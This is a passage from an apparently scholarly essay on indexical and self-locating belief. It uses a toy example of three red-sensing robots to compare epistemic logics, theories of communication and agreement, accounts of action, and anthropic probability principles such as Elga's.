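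Overwriting X can give a sentence the wrong meaning when it refers to both believers. In the earlier example, robot 2 monitors robot 1 in world w, and robot 1 monitors only robot 3. Suppose all the robots know this, know their own numbers, and know that the others know these things too. Robot 1 can then correctly think, "Robot 2 believes that it monitors me." With only one variable, "it" and "me" both become X, so the embedded formula is `monitors(X, X)`. Because the second belief operator overwrites X, the sentence then means that robot 2 believes that it monitors itself, which is false.

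The solution is to have each belief operator bind its own variable. Let `B(t, Y: φ)` mean that φ holds in all of agent t's alternatives, where Y denotes the agent that t might be in each alternative. All other variables keep their values. The formula `B(robot 1, X: B(robot 2, Y: monitors(Y, X)))` then has the right meaning, and the other ways of filling the two places in `monitors` with X and Y give three other thoughts that robot 1 might have.

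| Embedded formula | Robot 1's thought | Does robot 1 believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| `monitors(Y, X)` | Robot 2 believes that it monitors me | yes |
| `monitors(X, Y)` | Robot 2 believes that I monitor it | no |
| `monitors(Y, Y)` | Robot 2 believes that it monitors itself | no |
| `monitors(X, X)` | Robot 2 believes that I monitor myself | no |

A language that reuses one variable can express only the thought in the third row. Lespérance and Levesque's logic can express all four because it has ordinary variables as well as its only `self` term. Robot 1's true thought is `∃x (x = self ∧ By(robot 2, Know(monitors(self, x))))`. This formula saves the first value of `self` as x before the second `Know` changes it. Each additional believer would need another variable.

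### "John knows that he himself is rich"

Rapaport and colleagues built a program that interprets such reports. It stores information as a network of nodes in a system called SNePS, and they treat the network as the mind of an imaginary agent called Cassie. They wanted Cassie to reason by the rule that if A knows that p, then p. Castañeda had observed that this rule seems to fail for "he himself". It yields "he himself is rich" from "John knows that he himself is rich", where the pronoun no longer refers back to anyone.

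This caused a mistake in an early version of the program. The network had one node for John and another for John's concept of himself. It recorded "John knows that he himself is rich" as two things John knew about the second node, roughly "this is me" and "this is rich". In a test run, the user gave Cassie the rule, told her that she was poor, and then told her that John knew that he was rich. Cassie applied the rule to both things John knew. She accepted "this is me" as true, took it to be about herself, and said that she was rich.

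The solution was to remove the second node. Adding a special rule for "he himself" would not have worked, because the general rule would still have allowed the bad inference. If B1 is the node for John, the report becomes `Know(B1, rich(B1))`, the rule yields `rich(B1)`, and Cassie correctly concludes that John is rich. The network records separately that B1's name is "John", so the report does not imply that John knows his own name.

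Cassie still needs a way to think about herself, so the new version has a pointer, outside the network, to the node that represents her. She uses "I" for that node. When she reports what someone else believes, the program puts her pointer on a stack and uses "he" or "she" for the believer. Like the fresh variables, the stack keeps each believer's "I" separate.

Using B1 for both the believer and the person the belief is about does not turn every belief about oneself into a first-person belief, because one person sometimes has two nodes. Suppose Cassie hears that Oscar believes a certain man is rich, and she knows that the man is Oscar. She creates a new node for the man and records her own belief that he and Oscar are the same person. She does not conclude that Oscar believes that he himself is rich, because Oscar may not have recognised himself.

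With a variable for each believer, the rule that whatever is known is true needs only a small change. If t knows φ(Y), where Y is t's variable for itself, then φ(t) is true. Grove's version of the rule replaces his symbol "me" with a term for the knower. (The printed axiom has the replacement backwards, as Grove confirmed to Rapaport and colleagues.) Rapaport and colleagues object that the conclusion is an altered copy of what the knower knew, so Grove cannot say that Cassie and John believe the same thing. They can say so in SNePS, because one node represents both what John knows and what Cassie comes to believe.

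A model has to represent the difference between John's thought "I am rich" and Cassie's thought "John is rich". Grove puts this difference in the formula, while SNePS puts it in the pointers, much as Perry put it in belief states and kept the proposition the same.

Rapaport and colleagues also criticise Lespérance and Levesque's axiom `Know(φ) → φ`, arguing that `self` changes its function when it leaves the scope of `Know`. The criticism seems mistaken, because both sides of the axiom are about the same agent, as in `K φ → φ` in the egocentric logics. If the knower is someone else, the conclusion has to name that agent: `By(robot 2, Know(sees(self, red)))` implies `By(robot 2, sees(self, red))`.

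### What to store when another robot says "I see red"

Oscar can also tell Cassie, "I am rich." She stores the information under her node for Oscar, not the node for herself. A robot that receives the message "I see red" must likewise store it as information about the sender. If robot 1 sends the message in w and robot 3 copies `sees(X, red)` into its own memory, robot 3 will wrongly conclude that its own sensor sees red.

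The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "package-delivery" model of communication, in which the speaker has a belief and the listener ends up with the same one. This works for "robot 1 sees red" but not for "my pants are on fire". The speaker wants the listener to fetch water, but a listener who took on the same belief would think their own pants were on fire. The model also fails for "you are Rudolf Lingens", which the speaker says so that Lingens will believe "I am Rudolf Lingens", a belief the speaker does not share. In one alternative, which the encyclopedia calls "recentering", the listener forms a different belief that depends on how they are related to the speaker. For example, a robot that receives the message "I see red" comes to believe "the robot that sent me this message sees red".

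How much the receiver learns depends on what it knows about the sender. Suppose robot 2 knows its own number and that its sensor reads red, but knows nothing about the other two sensors, which leaves four possible worlds. It then receives an honest "I see red".

- If robot 2 knows that robot 1 sent the message, two worlds remain.
- If it knows only that another robot sent it, three remain, because the message rules out only the world where neither of the others sees red.
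- If the message might be an echo of its own broadcast, all four remain.

The receiver may also not know its own number. Suppose a robot has read red but knows nothing else about the world or which robot it is. Twelve world-agent pairs are still possible, and different messages rule out different pairs. The table covers the case where all messages are honest and the receiver can recognise messages from other robots.

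| What it receives | Pairs left | Does it know that another robot sees red? | Might it be robot 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | no | yes |
| A log entry: "robot 1 sees red" | 8 | no | yes |
| An unsigned message from another robot: "I see red" | 9 | yes | yes |
| Both of the above | 7 | yes | yes |
| A message from another robot: "I am robot 1 and I see red" | 4 | yes | no |

The log entry leaves fewer pairs than the unsigned message, but the receiver cannot learn from it whether any other robot sees red, because the receiver may itself be robot 1. The signed message is more informative than the log entry and the unsigned message together. From it the receiver learns that the sender is robot 1 and, since it knows it is not the sender, that it is not robot 1 itself. If the receiver could not rule out that the message was an echo of its own, the signed message would leave the same eight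 pairs as the log entry.

Sometimes the receiver must also know where it is relative to the sender. Suppose robots 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row from west to east, all facing north. Robot 2 reports an obstacle straight ahead. The obstacle is to robot 1's right and to robot 3's left. A robot that does not know whether it is robot 1 or robot 3 can mark the obstacle on a map and pass the report on accurately, but it cannot tell whether the obstacle is to its left or its right.

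### What agreeing agents have in common

If the receiver does not end up with the sender's belief, the two may share only zeroth-person statements after a successful message. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "decentering", robot 1's "I see red" conveys "robot 1 sees red", and each robot works out what this means for itself. As the encyclopedia points out, the view requires that for every first-person belief there is a zeroth-person statement equivalent to it, given everything the speaker is certain of.

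Once robot 1 in Lopez's example has read red and knows that the world is w, no zeroth-person statement is equivalent to its suspicion that it is robot 1 and not robot 2. Stalnaker can supply an equivalent statement only by adding worlds in which the robots have swapped places.

A different proposal lets speakers pass on first-person beliefs unchanged if these are likely to be true of the listener too. "We are in Amsterdam" and "it's getting hot in here" usually meet this condition when two people talk face to face. The proposal predicts that such statements will fail when the speaker and the listener are in different places. Robots in the same room could share "the light in here is red" this way, but not "my sensor sees red", so the proposal does not explain robot 1's original message.

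The content of a statement can also mark several agents at once. In the encyclopedia's example, Andy tells Mike, "You are better at basketball than me." The content is a set of possibilities, each made up of a world, a time and two individuals, in which the second individual is better at basketball than the first. Andy is the first individual and Mike the second, so each draws a different conclusion about himself from the same content. The encyclopedia cites papers by Torre and Ninan from 2010, among others, for similar accounts.

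For the robots, this means using a second free variable, so that X is the speaker and Y is the listener (time is left out). Eight worlds and six ways to choose a speaker and a different listener give 48 possibilities. "I see red and you don't" is `sees(X, red) ∧ ¬sees(Y, red)`, which is true in 12 of them. When robot 1 says this to robot 3, robot 1 can store "I see red and the robot I am talking to does not", and robot 3 can store "I do not see red and the robot talking to me does". According to the encyclopedia, such contents describe the conversation as a whole and are not good candidates for what either participant believes. It therefore treats the proposal as a way of carrying out recentering.

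In *Shared indexical belief*, Spencer accepts technical repairs to the theory of content but argues that they remove the familiar account of agreement without replacing it. On that account, two people completely agree about what the world is like if their beliefs have the same propositional contents.

The robot example shows why the old account fails once contents are sets of pairs. Suppose robots 1 and 3 know that the world is w, and each knows its own number. They agree about everything, but robot 1's only remaining pair is (w, robot 1) and robot 3's is (w, robot 3). Now suppose robot 2 wrongly believes it is robot 1. Its only remaining pair is also (w, robot 1), so its beliefs have the same content as robot 1's, even though the two disagree about which of them is robot 1. Feit and Capone similarly observe that "believes that he himself is clever" can be true of several people, but that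 it is hard to say in what sense they share a belief.

Marking two agents suggests a better test of agreement between robots that are in contact. Each robot's alternatives now have the form (world, me, you), and two robots agree completely if swapping "me" and "you" in all of one robot's alternatives gives the other's. Robot 1 has (w, robot 1, robot 3) and robot 3 has (w, robot 3, robot 1), so they pass. Robot 1 and robot 2 fail, because robot 2 mistakenly puts robot 1 in the "me" position, as robot 1 does. The test does not fully answer Spencer's question, because people who have never met can also agree about what the world is like, but they have no one to put in the "you" position.

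### Common knowledge among agents known by a role

Agents often know the other members of a group only by a role, such as "robots that see red", and who has the role may vary from world to world. In *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names*, Bílková, Christoff and Roy (2021) study what such groups know. Building on Grove and Halpern's logic, they use names that can refer to one agent, several agents or none. In their notation, Eₙφ means that everyone with the name n knows φ, and Sₙφ means that someone with that name does.

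The new operator Cₙφ expresses common knowledge. It means that everyone named n knows φ, that everyone named n knows that everyone named n knows φ, and so on without end. At each step, "everyone named n" refers to the agents who have that name in the world under consideration, who may not be the ones who have it in the actual world.

One of their examples, about two people who each know a different political fact, has the same structure as a case with just two robots, 1 and 2, that each know their own reading but not the other's. The name n stands for "robots that see red".

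| World | Who has the name n | What robot 1 cannot rule out | What robot 2 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see red | 1 and 2 | both, only 1 | both, only 2 |
| Only 1 sees red | 1 | both, only 1 | only 1, neither |
| Only 2 sees red | 2 | only 2, neither | both, only 2 |
| Neither sees red | nobody | only 2, neither | only 1, neither |

Suppose both robots see red. Robot 1 cannot rule out the world where only it sees red. In that world, only robot 1's beliefs count, because it is the only robot that sees red, and it still considers only these two worlds possible. The same reasoning applies to robot 2, so no chain of worlds that the robots seeing red consider possible leads to the world where neither does. The robots that see red therefore have common knowledge that at least one robot sees red.

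Robots 1 and 2 are the only robots that see red, but it is not common knowledge between them, in the ordinary sense, that at least one robot sees red. Robot 1 cannot rule out a world where only robot 1 sees red, and in that world robot 2 could not rule out that neither does. So robot 1 does not know that robot 2 knows that at least one robot sees red. Robot 2 does not see red in that world, so its doubts there affect ordinary common knowledge between the two but not common knowledge among the robots that see red.

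A fact can also be common knowledge in a group with fixed members but not among the agents who share a name, even if the two groups currently have the same members. Let m name the robots that see no red, and suppose that only robot 1 sees red, so robot 2 is the only robot named m. Robot 2 knows that robot 2 sees no red, so this fact is common knowledge in the fixed group containing only robot 2. But robot 2 cannot rule out a world where neither robot sees red. In that world robot 1 is also named m and does not know what robot 2's sensor shows. The fact that robot 2 sees no red is therefore not common knowledge among the robots named m.

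The rule that whatever is known is true can fail when a name refers to nobody. If both robots see red, nobody is named m, so Eₘφ ("everyone named m knows φ") is trivially true for every φ, including false ones. Sₘφ ("someone named m knows φ") does imply φ, because it requires an actual knower.

Bílková and colleagues compare their operator with an earlier kind of common knowledge, which allows for agents not knowing whether they belong to the group. The earlier kind uses conditional knowledge of the form "agent i knows that if i is in n, then φ", which researchers introduced for computer processes that might be faulty. For example, a robot that reads red but cannot tell whether its sensor works may not know that there is red light in front of it, but it does know that there is red light if its own sensor works. Bílková and colleagues' models allow this uncertainty about roles, but they use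 the fixed rule, so no agent in them can wonder which agent it is.

A group can also have common knowledge about its members' first-person knowledge. With K for knowledge in place of B, "every robot that sees red knows that it itself sees red" is written `∀Y (sees(Y, red) → K(Y, Z: sees(Z, red)))`. Both variables are bound, so the sentence is a zeroth-person statement. It is true in all four worlds of the two-robot example and is therefore common knowledge among the robots that see red, even though neither robot knows whether the other sees red.

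## How the variable is tied to sensors and action

Lespérance and Levesque designed their logic to describe what an agent must know before it can achieve a goal by acting. They illustrate it with a single robot on a grid of squares. The robot can move forward one square, turn 90 degrees left or right, pick up or put down an object on its own square, and sense whether that square has an object on it and what shape the object is. Objects do not block the robot, so it can stand over one.

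### What the grid robot has to know

The terms `self` and `now` and the operators `Know` and `By` work as before, and `here` is short for the position of `self`. A further operator, `Can`, describes ability:

`Can(A, φ)` means `∃d Know(d = A ∧ Res(A, φ))`.

The variable d ranges over primitive actions, such as "send grasping signal to hand". `Res(A, φ)` means that `self` can physically do A next and that φ must hold afterwards. The agent therefore has to know which primitive action A is, and that doing it would achieve φ. Someone who knows that dialling the right combination would open a safe, but does not know the combination, fails the first condition. For a two-step plan, the agent must be able to use the first step to reach a state in which it can achieve φ by the second, but it need not know both steps at the start.

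Lespérance and Levesque assume that if there is an object here and the agent is holding nothing, `PICKUP` results in the agent holding that object. The table shows what this assumption implies for a robot that knows it is holding nothing.

| What else the robot knows | Must it be able to get hold of an object? | How |
|---|---|---|
| There is an object at (4, 2), where the robot in fact is | no | |
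| There is an object here | yes | `PICKUP` |
| There is an object where agent a is, and the robot is in fact a | no | |
| There is an object one square ahead | yes | `FORWARD`, then `PICKUP` |
| There is an object here or one square ahead | yes | `SENSE`, then `PICKUP` or `FORWARD` and `PICKUP` |

Both failures come from the robot's ignorance about itself. A robot at (4, 2) may be unable to rule out that it is at (7, 5), where `PICKUP` might not work. Likewise, agent a may be unable to rule out that it is some other agent b on a different square. If a knows that there is an object *here*, then a can provably pick it up, but the proof fails when `here` is replaced with `Pos(a)`, the position of a.

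R. C. Moore's earlier theory of ability required agents to know de re, of themselves, that their action would achieve the goal. Lespérance and Levesque conclude from the case of agent a that such knowledge is not sufficient for ability. They add that it is not necessary either, because a robot that knows there is an object here can pick it up without such knowledge.

The robot can act on an object's relative position without knowing its own coordinates or which way is north. Suppose the robot is at (4, 2) facing north and a ball is at (4, 3). Subtracting the robot's position from the ball's gives (0, 1), or one square north. Rotating this into the robot's frame, where the first axis points ahead, gives (1, 0), or one square ahead.

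A map gives absolute positions, so the robot must first locate itself on it. Suppose the map shows that the only cube on the grid is at (4, 2). The robot is there but doesn't know it. It performs `SENSE` and learns that there is a cube here, so it can infer `here = (4, 2)`. If there were two cubes, the same reading would leave two possible positions, just as reading red in world w leaves open whether a robot is robot 1 or robot 2. Once the robot knows its position and orientation, it can convert the ball's position on the map into "one square ahead" and fetch it. But the conversion depends on a sensor reading that the robot already understands as being about `here`.

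### Connecting X to a sensor and wheels

These results rely on two assumptions about the robot's body. When there is an object on the robot's square, `SENSE` must make the robot know that there is an object *here*, and `PICKUP` must close the hand of the robot that performs it. "Send grasping signal to hand" does not specify whose hand, so the logician's second assumption holds only if an engineer makes sure that the signal reaches the right one.

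The three robots that should brake for red need similar connections. These must write the reading of each robot's own sensor into its own memory as `sees(X, red)` or `¬sees(X, red)`, and carry the command `brake(X)` to its own wheels. Suppose that in w, where robot 1 sees red and robot 3 does not, a mechanic connects robot 3's memory to various parts of the two robots. The memory always contains the rule "if `sees(X, red)`, then `brake(X)`", and nothing else controls the wheels it is connected to.

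| Sensor | Wheels | What the memory stores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot 3's | robot 3's | `¬sees(X, red)` | Robot 3 correctly keeps moving |
| robot 1's | robot 3's | `sees(X, red)` | Robot 3 brakes, although its sensor detects no red |
| robot 3's | robot 1's | `¬sees(X, red)` | Robot 1 keeps moving, although its sensor detects red |
| robot 1's | robot 1's | `sees(X, red)` | Robot 1 correctly brakes |

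In the last row, the memory is inside robot 3 but works as robot 1's controller, so it makes sense to interpret X as robot 1. When the sensor and wheels belong to different robots, no interpretation works, because either the stored sentence is false or the command reaches a robot other than X. Kaplan's rule, which assigns the agent of the context to X, does not help because it is unclear which robot is the agent.

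Storing another sentence, such as `X = robot 3`, would not fix the connections, because that sentence also contains X and could be in memory however the mechanic had arranged the cables. Perry's descriptions of the messy shopper led to a similar regress, but in a robot the regress ends with a physical connection.

### Whether X is an indexical or a name

If X's connections to sensors and action explain its special role, X may not need a special kind of meaning. Millikan (2021), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revision of a 1990 paper, accepts that people need a special way of thinking about themselves to act, but denies that it is indexical. She calls her inner symbol for herself "@RM". It is special because of its connection to her abilities, since it stands for the one person whose behaviour she knows how to control directly. Otherwise, she treats it as a proper name.

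Millikan's argument rests on how people interpret indexicals. If a postcard from Barcelona reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", the reader has to know who wrote it to know whom "I" refers to, which is why the writer, Alvin, signs it. Nobody interprets "@RM" this way. Millikan does not have to check whose head the symbol is in to know whom it refers to.

Millikan argues that even if everybody had the same inner word "I", referring to a different person in each head, it would be indexical only for God or for someone reading several people's brains. The robots' designer is in that position. Given printouts of three memories that all contain `sees(X, red)`, the designer must know which machine each came from to tell which robot `X` refers to. Robot 1 never has to identify the source of its own memory, but it does have to identify the source of messages from other robots. A robot that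 sends the bare formula `sees(X, red)` therefore turns its private name into a public indexical.

In *Now*, Ismail reaches the same conclusion about "I" for artificial agents. An agent's internal language is private, so its "I" always refers to the same thinker. He therefore treats "I" as an ordinary constant that is "psychologically marked for action".

A robot may still not know which robot such a constant refers to. Any interpretation of the sentences in its memory specifies a world and the individual that the constant names in that world, so it amounts to a world-agent pair. After robot 1 reads red in w, its stored sentences are true whether the constant names robot 1 or robot 2. A single robot reasoning about itself can therefore draw exactly the same conclusions whether X is a free variable or a name with an unknown bearer.

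Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* that indexical thoughts cannot explain Perry's cases if minds work by computation. To infer "something is both F and G" from "a is F" and "a is G", a reasoning mechanism must detect that both premises contain the same type of symbol. If the mind had a single symbol "that" which could refer to different things, someone who looked at a cat and then at a dog would be liable to combine "that is a cat" with "that is a dog" and conclude that something is both a cat and a dog. The mechanism could avoid this mistake by labelling each use with its referent, but the labelled symbols would then be of different types and would look like names, as a "now" labelled "3 p.m." looks like a name for 3 p.m.

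Ball concedes that this problem does not arise for "I", which cannot change its reference during one person's reasoning. But he asks what could show that one person's thoughts about herself follow the same semantic rule as another's, and he doubts that their effects on behaviour could. An intelligent coral that could hardly move might think "I am hungry" and do almost nothing about it. Conversely, a creature with a parasite might eat whenever it judged that the parasite was hungry, and this judgement would have much the same effects as a person's "I am hungry".

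This makes it hard to define a shared "I" for corals and people. The three robots are an easier case because they run the same program and X has the same connections in each. Their designer can state one rule for all three: X refers to the robot whose sensor and wheels are connected to the memory. Ball's question therefore has an answer when the thinkers have a common design. Millikan could also accept the rule if it describes how the designer interprets the robots, not something each robot has to apply.

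### Acting without a belief about oneself

A robot might not need a symbol for itself. Millikan suspects that people's perceptions and intentions usually contain nothing that stands for the self. She compares them to the honeybee's dance, which indicates the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. No part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun, since a bee never needs to indicate a direction relative to anything else. Similarly, a person's intentions guide only that person's actions, so they don't need to specify who should act. In the variable-free language, a robot can likewise store `red` and follow the rule "if `red`, brake" without a symbol for itself.

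In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue that an explanation of an action can be complete without any indexical belief or desire. In their example, François ducks under a table because someone is about to shoot him. He believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will not be shot if he ducks. Defenders of the first person would add that François must also believe "I am François".

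The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* describes an objection by Ninan and Torre that has the same form as the bear case. Anais might share François's beliefs and desire but run for help while he ducks. Cappelen and Dever's "Action Inventory Model" can explain the difference without an indexical. Each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action only if it matches one of them. François's ducking is in his inventory but not in Anais's.

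An agent need not have a belief about its own abilities to match an intention to its inventory of actions. Cappelen and Dever imagine a demigod, Semiramis, who can put a beer on the table simply by intending it but cannot do the same with a biscuit. She could form intentions indiscriminately and let some of them fail, or electric shocks could train her not to form intentions about biscuits.

Cappelen and Dever offer the model only as a proof of concept, and they give other examples. In one, a god causes every movement, and sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger and wants François not to be. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François". They see no reason why gods would have to be unhelpful, and one possible case of action without first-person belief is enough to refute the claim that action always requires it. They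 add that if François and the god seem to be acting together, one can make the god less like another agent and more like a basic causal force.

Cappelen and Dever's helpful god would also let agent *a* pick up the object where *a* is, even if *a* did not know that it was itself *a*. Lespérance and Levesque say that *a* may be unable to do this. These claims are compatible, because `Can` requires agents to know that their own action would succeed, whereas Cappelen and Dever require only that suitable beliefs and desires bring the action about.

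Cappelen and Dever show that the link to action does not have to be a belief, but their examples still include a link. If robot 1's inventory contains "robot 1 brakes", something must connect the name "robot 1" to robot 1's wheels. In that machine, the name has the same function as X or "@RM". If the robot instead forms the intention that unit A17 brake, nothing happens unless somebody has also connected "unit A17" to the wheels, even if it is another name for the same robot. A helpful god could match every name to its bearer, but an engineer has to connect each name separately or let the robot infer `X = unit A17`.

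### Ismail's "now"

Ismail thinks that "now" is indexical even in a private language, because thinking takes time and "now" refers to a later time with each new thought. An agent also has to treat the present differently from the past. It has to leave the building if it learns that the fire alarm is sounding now, but it can simply remember the fact if it learns that the alarm sounded yesterday.

He nevertheless keeps "now" out of the language in which the agent stores its beliefs. His agent has one layer for beliefs, one for perception and motor routines, and one that controls the sensors and motors. The beliefs are in ordinary first-order logic, with a constant `I` and names for times. In the middle layer, a variable called NOW holds the name of the current time. When the agent performs a basic action, a single rule starts the motor routine, records the belief that `I` performed the action,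 and moves NOW forward. Lespérance and Levesque keep `now` in the language, so their agent must revise at least one belief whenever the time changes.

Instructions of the form `Whenever(s, A)` connect beliefs to actions. The agent does A if it believes that s holds at the time stored in NOW. Ismail applies this to the messy shopper, whose instruction is `Whenever(Messy(I), FixIt)`.

| NOW | What Perry believes | Does he fix the sack? |
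|---|---|---|
| t₁ | My name is Perry | no |
| t₂ | c₁ wrote "The Problem of the Essential Indexical", and c₁ is making a mess | no |
| t₃ | I am c₁, so I am making a mess | yes |

If the instruction were `Whenever(Messy(c₁), FixIt)`, Perry would act at t₂, before realising that he was c₁. The instruction would play the same role as the helpful god. It would work because `FixIt` always starts Perry's own motor routine, but the programmer would need a separate instruction for every description that might turn out to fit him.

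Some philosophers agree that time provides the better case for essential indexicals. Replying to José Luis Bermúdez, Morgan says that believers in non-indexical explanations can deny that attitudes expressed with "I" are indexical, and he finds a more effective argument in attitudes about times. But Millikan rejects mental indexicals for time too. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. She compares this to a drawing in which one centimetre represents one centimetre, which nobody would suspect of containing an indexical.

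Ismail's design makes this disagreement less important. None of the agent's stored beliefs contains "now", and the names t₁, t₂ and t₃ satisfy Ball's demand that symbols for different times be of different types. But the machine still needs something that changes as time passes, as NOW does. It doesn't need a corresponding variable for the agent, because the same body stays connected to `I`.

### Perry's reply

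Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says that many critics have misread him. He gives the example of Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. She then looks at her watch, says "The meeting starts now", and dashes off. Only her second sentence explains her departure to Fred, although both refer to the same time. In this sense "now" is essential to what she conveys. Perry denies having claimed that Jane needed an inner word "now" to act.

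Perry's account of perception and action is close to Millikan's. When someone in a bar sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer, he learns something about himself: that there is a beer in front of him. He then reaches out and brings the beer to his own lips. Perry says that no special indexical word or idea is needed to mark whose perception it is. The same movement brings different mugs to different drinkers, which Perry calls efficiency. Because perception and action are efficient, one evolved design can work for millions of creatures in different places.

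Storing X in the robots' memories is also efficient, because all three can run the same program as long as each copy connects X to its own machine. If every robot used its own number instead, the manufacturer would have to change the program for each one.

In *Demystifying the Myth*, De Ponte defends Perry, particularly against Cappelen and Dever. She argues that the indexical in "I am making a mess" is part of what Perry wanted to explain, and that he explains it by distinguishing beliefs from belief states. He never claimed that every explanation of an action must mention an indexical, and he didn't think that replacing "I" with "John Perry" could make such an explanation false. The replacement only changes what the sentence conveys and how well it explains the action.

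De Ponte also distinguishes two kinds of example. In the supermarket, Perry believed the same thing in two ways, and comparisons with pairs of names, such as Magidor's, work for cases like this. Heimson and Hume believe different things in the same way, and de Ponte argues that ordinary names give no parallel. Robots 1 and 2 are like Heimson and Hume because both store `sees(X, red)`, but each brakes its own wheels. Cappelen and Dever dismiss such cases as irrelevant, but anyone who wants identical programs to control different machines has to explain them.

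This defence works for Perry's own claims, but not for the stronger claim that all action requires a first-person belief, which Cappelen and Dever targeted in the case of François. De Ponte also groups Millikan with them as people who consider the whole issue an illusion. This seems unfair, because Millikan agrees that something like "@RM" is essential and mainly disagrees with Perry's 2022 position about what to call it.

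### Content or architecture

Suppose an engineer builds the three robots in each of the following ways and connects them correctly.

| Design | What robot 1 stores | Same program in all three? | Can robot 1 express "I may be robot 2"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for the self | `sees(X, red)` | yes | yes, using `X = robot 2` |
| Own number | `sees(robot 1, red)` | no | no |
| No symbol for the self | `red` | yes | only with a further statement, "is robot 2" |

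All three designs brake at the right times, so we cannot tell from braking whether X is an indexical, a name or a free variable. That question is about content, and it is the one Millikan and Kaplan dispute. Ball's conclusion is also about content, although he reaches it from a premise about how reasoning mechanisms sort symbols.

Cappelen and Dever's examples show that the link to action does not have to go through a belief, which is a point about architecture. Ismail also disagrees with Lespérance and Levesque about architecture, specifically about which part of the agent should hold "now". An engineer can compare these proposals by what each requires the agent to store, update and connect.

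A robot that has lost track of its number can use X to consider whether it is robot 1 or robot 2, and how likely each answer is. It could not do this if its only name for itself were "robot 1".

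## Probability over worlds and over agents

A sensor reading can change both how likely a robot thinks different worlds are and how likely it thinks it is to be robot 1. Suppose a robot that has lost its number still considers only two worlds possible, u and w, and thinks them equally likely. In u, only robot 1 sees red. In w, as before, robots 1 and 2 see red.

If the robot learns only that some robot sees red, each world keeps probability 1/2, because `∃X sees(X, red)` is true in both. Now suppose the robot reads its own sensor and learns `sees(X, red)` with X free. Suppose also that it initially considered itself equally likely to be any of the three robots in each world, so each of the six world-agent pairs began with probability 1/6.

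| Pair | Before | Does this robot see red? | After reading red |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, robot 1) | 1/6 | yes | 1/3 |
| (u, robot 2) | 1/6 | no | 0 |
| (u, robot 3) | 1/6 | no | 0 |
| (w, robot 1) | 1/6 | yes | 1/3 |
| (w, robot 2) | 1/6 | yes | 1/3 |
| (w, robot 3) | 1/6 | no | 0 |

The probability of w rises to 2/3 because a red reading is twice as common in w as in u. Binding X therefore loses information about both which world is actual and which robot is reasoning.

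The answer also depends on how the robot divided its probability among being robot 1, 2 or 3. A robot that is sure it is robot 1 learns nothing about the world from reading red, since robot 1 sees red in both worlds. A robot that is sure it is robot 2 learns that the world is w. If the robot's probabilities of being robots 1, 2 and 3 are q₁, q₂ and q₃ in both worlds, then after it reads red the probability of w is (q₁ + q₂) / (2q₁ + q₂). Neither the rules for free variables nor Lopez's Here and Absent gives these probabilities.

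### Equal probability for duplicates

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga argues that agents in this position should divide their probability equally. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when his enemies tell him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences match his own from moment to moment, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, which gives him a good reason to surrender.

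Elga's principle applies to two world-agent pairs only if they belong to the same world and the two agents cannot tell their states apart from the inside. (His pairs also include a time.) He calls dropping the same-world condition absurd, because people would then have to think it as likely as not that they were brains in vats. If nothing else distinguishes the three robots before they read their sensors, the principle gives each of them a third of each world's probability. It does not determine how to divide probability between u and w.

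His argument uses a story about Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about Al's probability for heads when he wakes:

1. It should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the duplication does not depend on the coin.
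3. It should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Let p be Al's probability that he is Al. By the first two claims, "heads and I am Al" has probability 0.1p, and "tails and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − p). The third claim then requires 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)) = 0.1, which is true only if p = 1/2.

To defend the third claim, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. He says that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) reply in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this is circular, because waking is irrelevant to the coin only for someone who already thinks the two identities equally likely. Suppose Al would have been 90% confident of being Al if both had woken.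 On finding himself awake in the changed story, he should raise his probability for heads from 10% to 50%, because Al wakes only if the coin lands heads.

Elga told Azhar and colleagues by email that one could accept the third claim as a premise if it seems plausible on its own. They do not find it plausible on its own, although they think equal probability is a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity.

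Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects even to the default, arguing that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A coin toss is a risk with a known chance, but Al may have no basis for any precise probability that he is the duplicate. As Azhar and colleagues report, Weatherson suggests that a range of probabilities may be more appropriate. After reading red, a robot that allowed every division among the three numbers could conclude only that the probability of w was between 1/2 and 1.

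A designer can avoid this dispute by assigning the robots' numbers at random, which makes 1/3 an ordinary chance. This solution doesn't apply to Al, because no random process determined who Al is.

### One robot or two

Dividing probability equally among the agents within each world is not enough if the worlds contain different numbers of agents. Suppose a factory tossed a fair coin to decide whether to build one robot or two, and every robot it builds sees red. If a robot knows this and sees red, what probability should it assign to being the only robot?

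*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Radford Neal, 2006) discusses two assumptions that bear on such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Neal takes from philosopher Nick Bostrom, agents should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some "reference class", such as all robots. Under the self-indication assumption, they should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers.

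With self-sampling alone, each world keeps its original probability and the agents in it share that probability equally. Adding self-indication means multiplying each world's probability by its number of agents and rescaling the results to add up to 1 before the agents share them.

| Pair | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| (one-robot world, robot 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (two-robot world, robot 1) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
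| (two-robot world, robot 2) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

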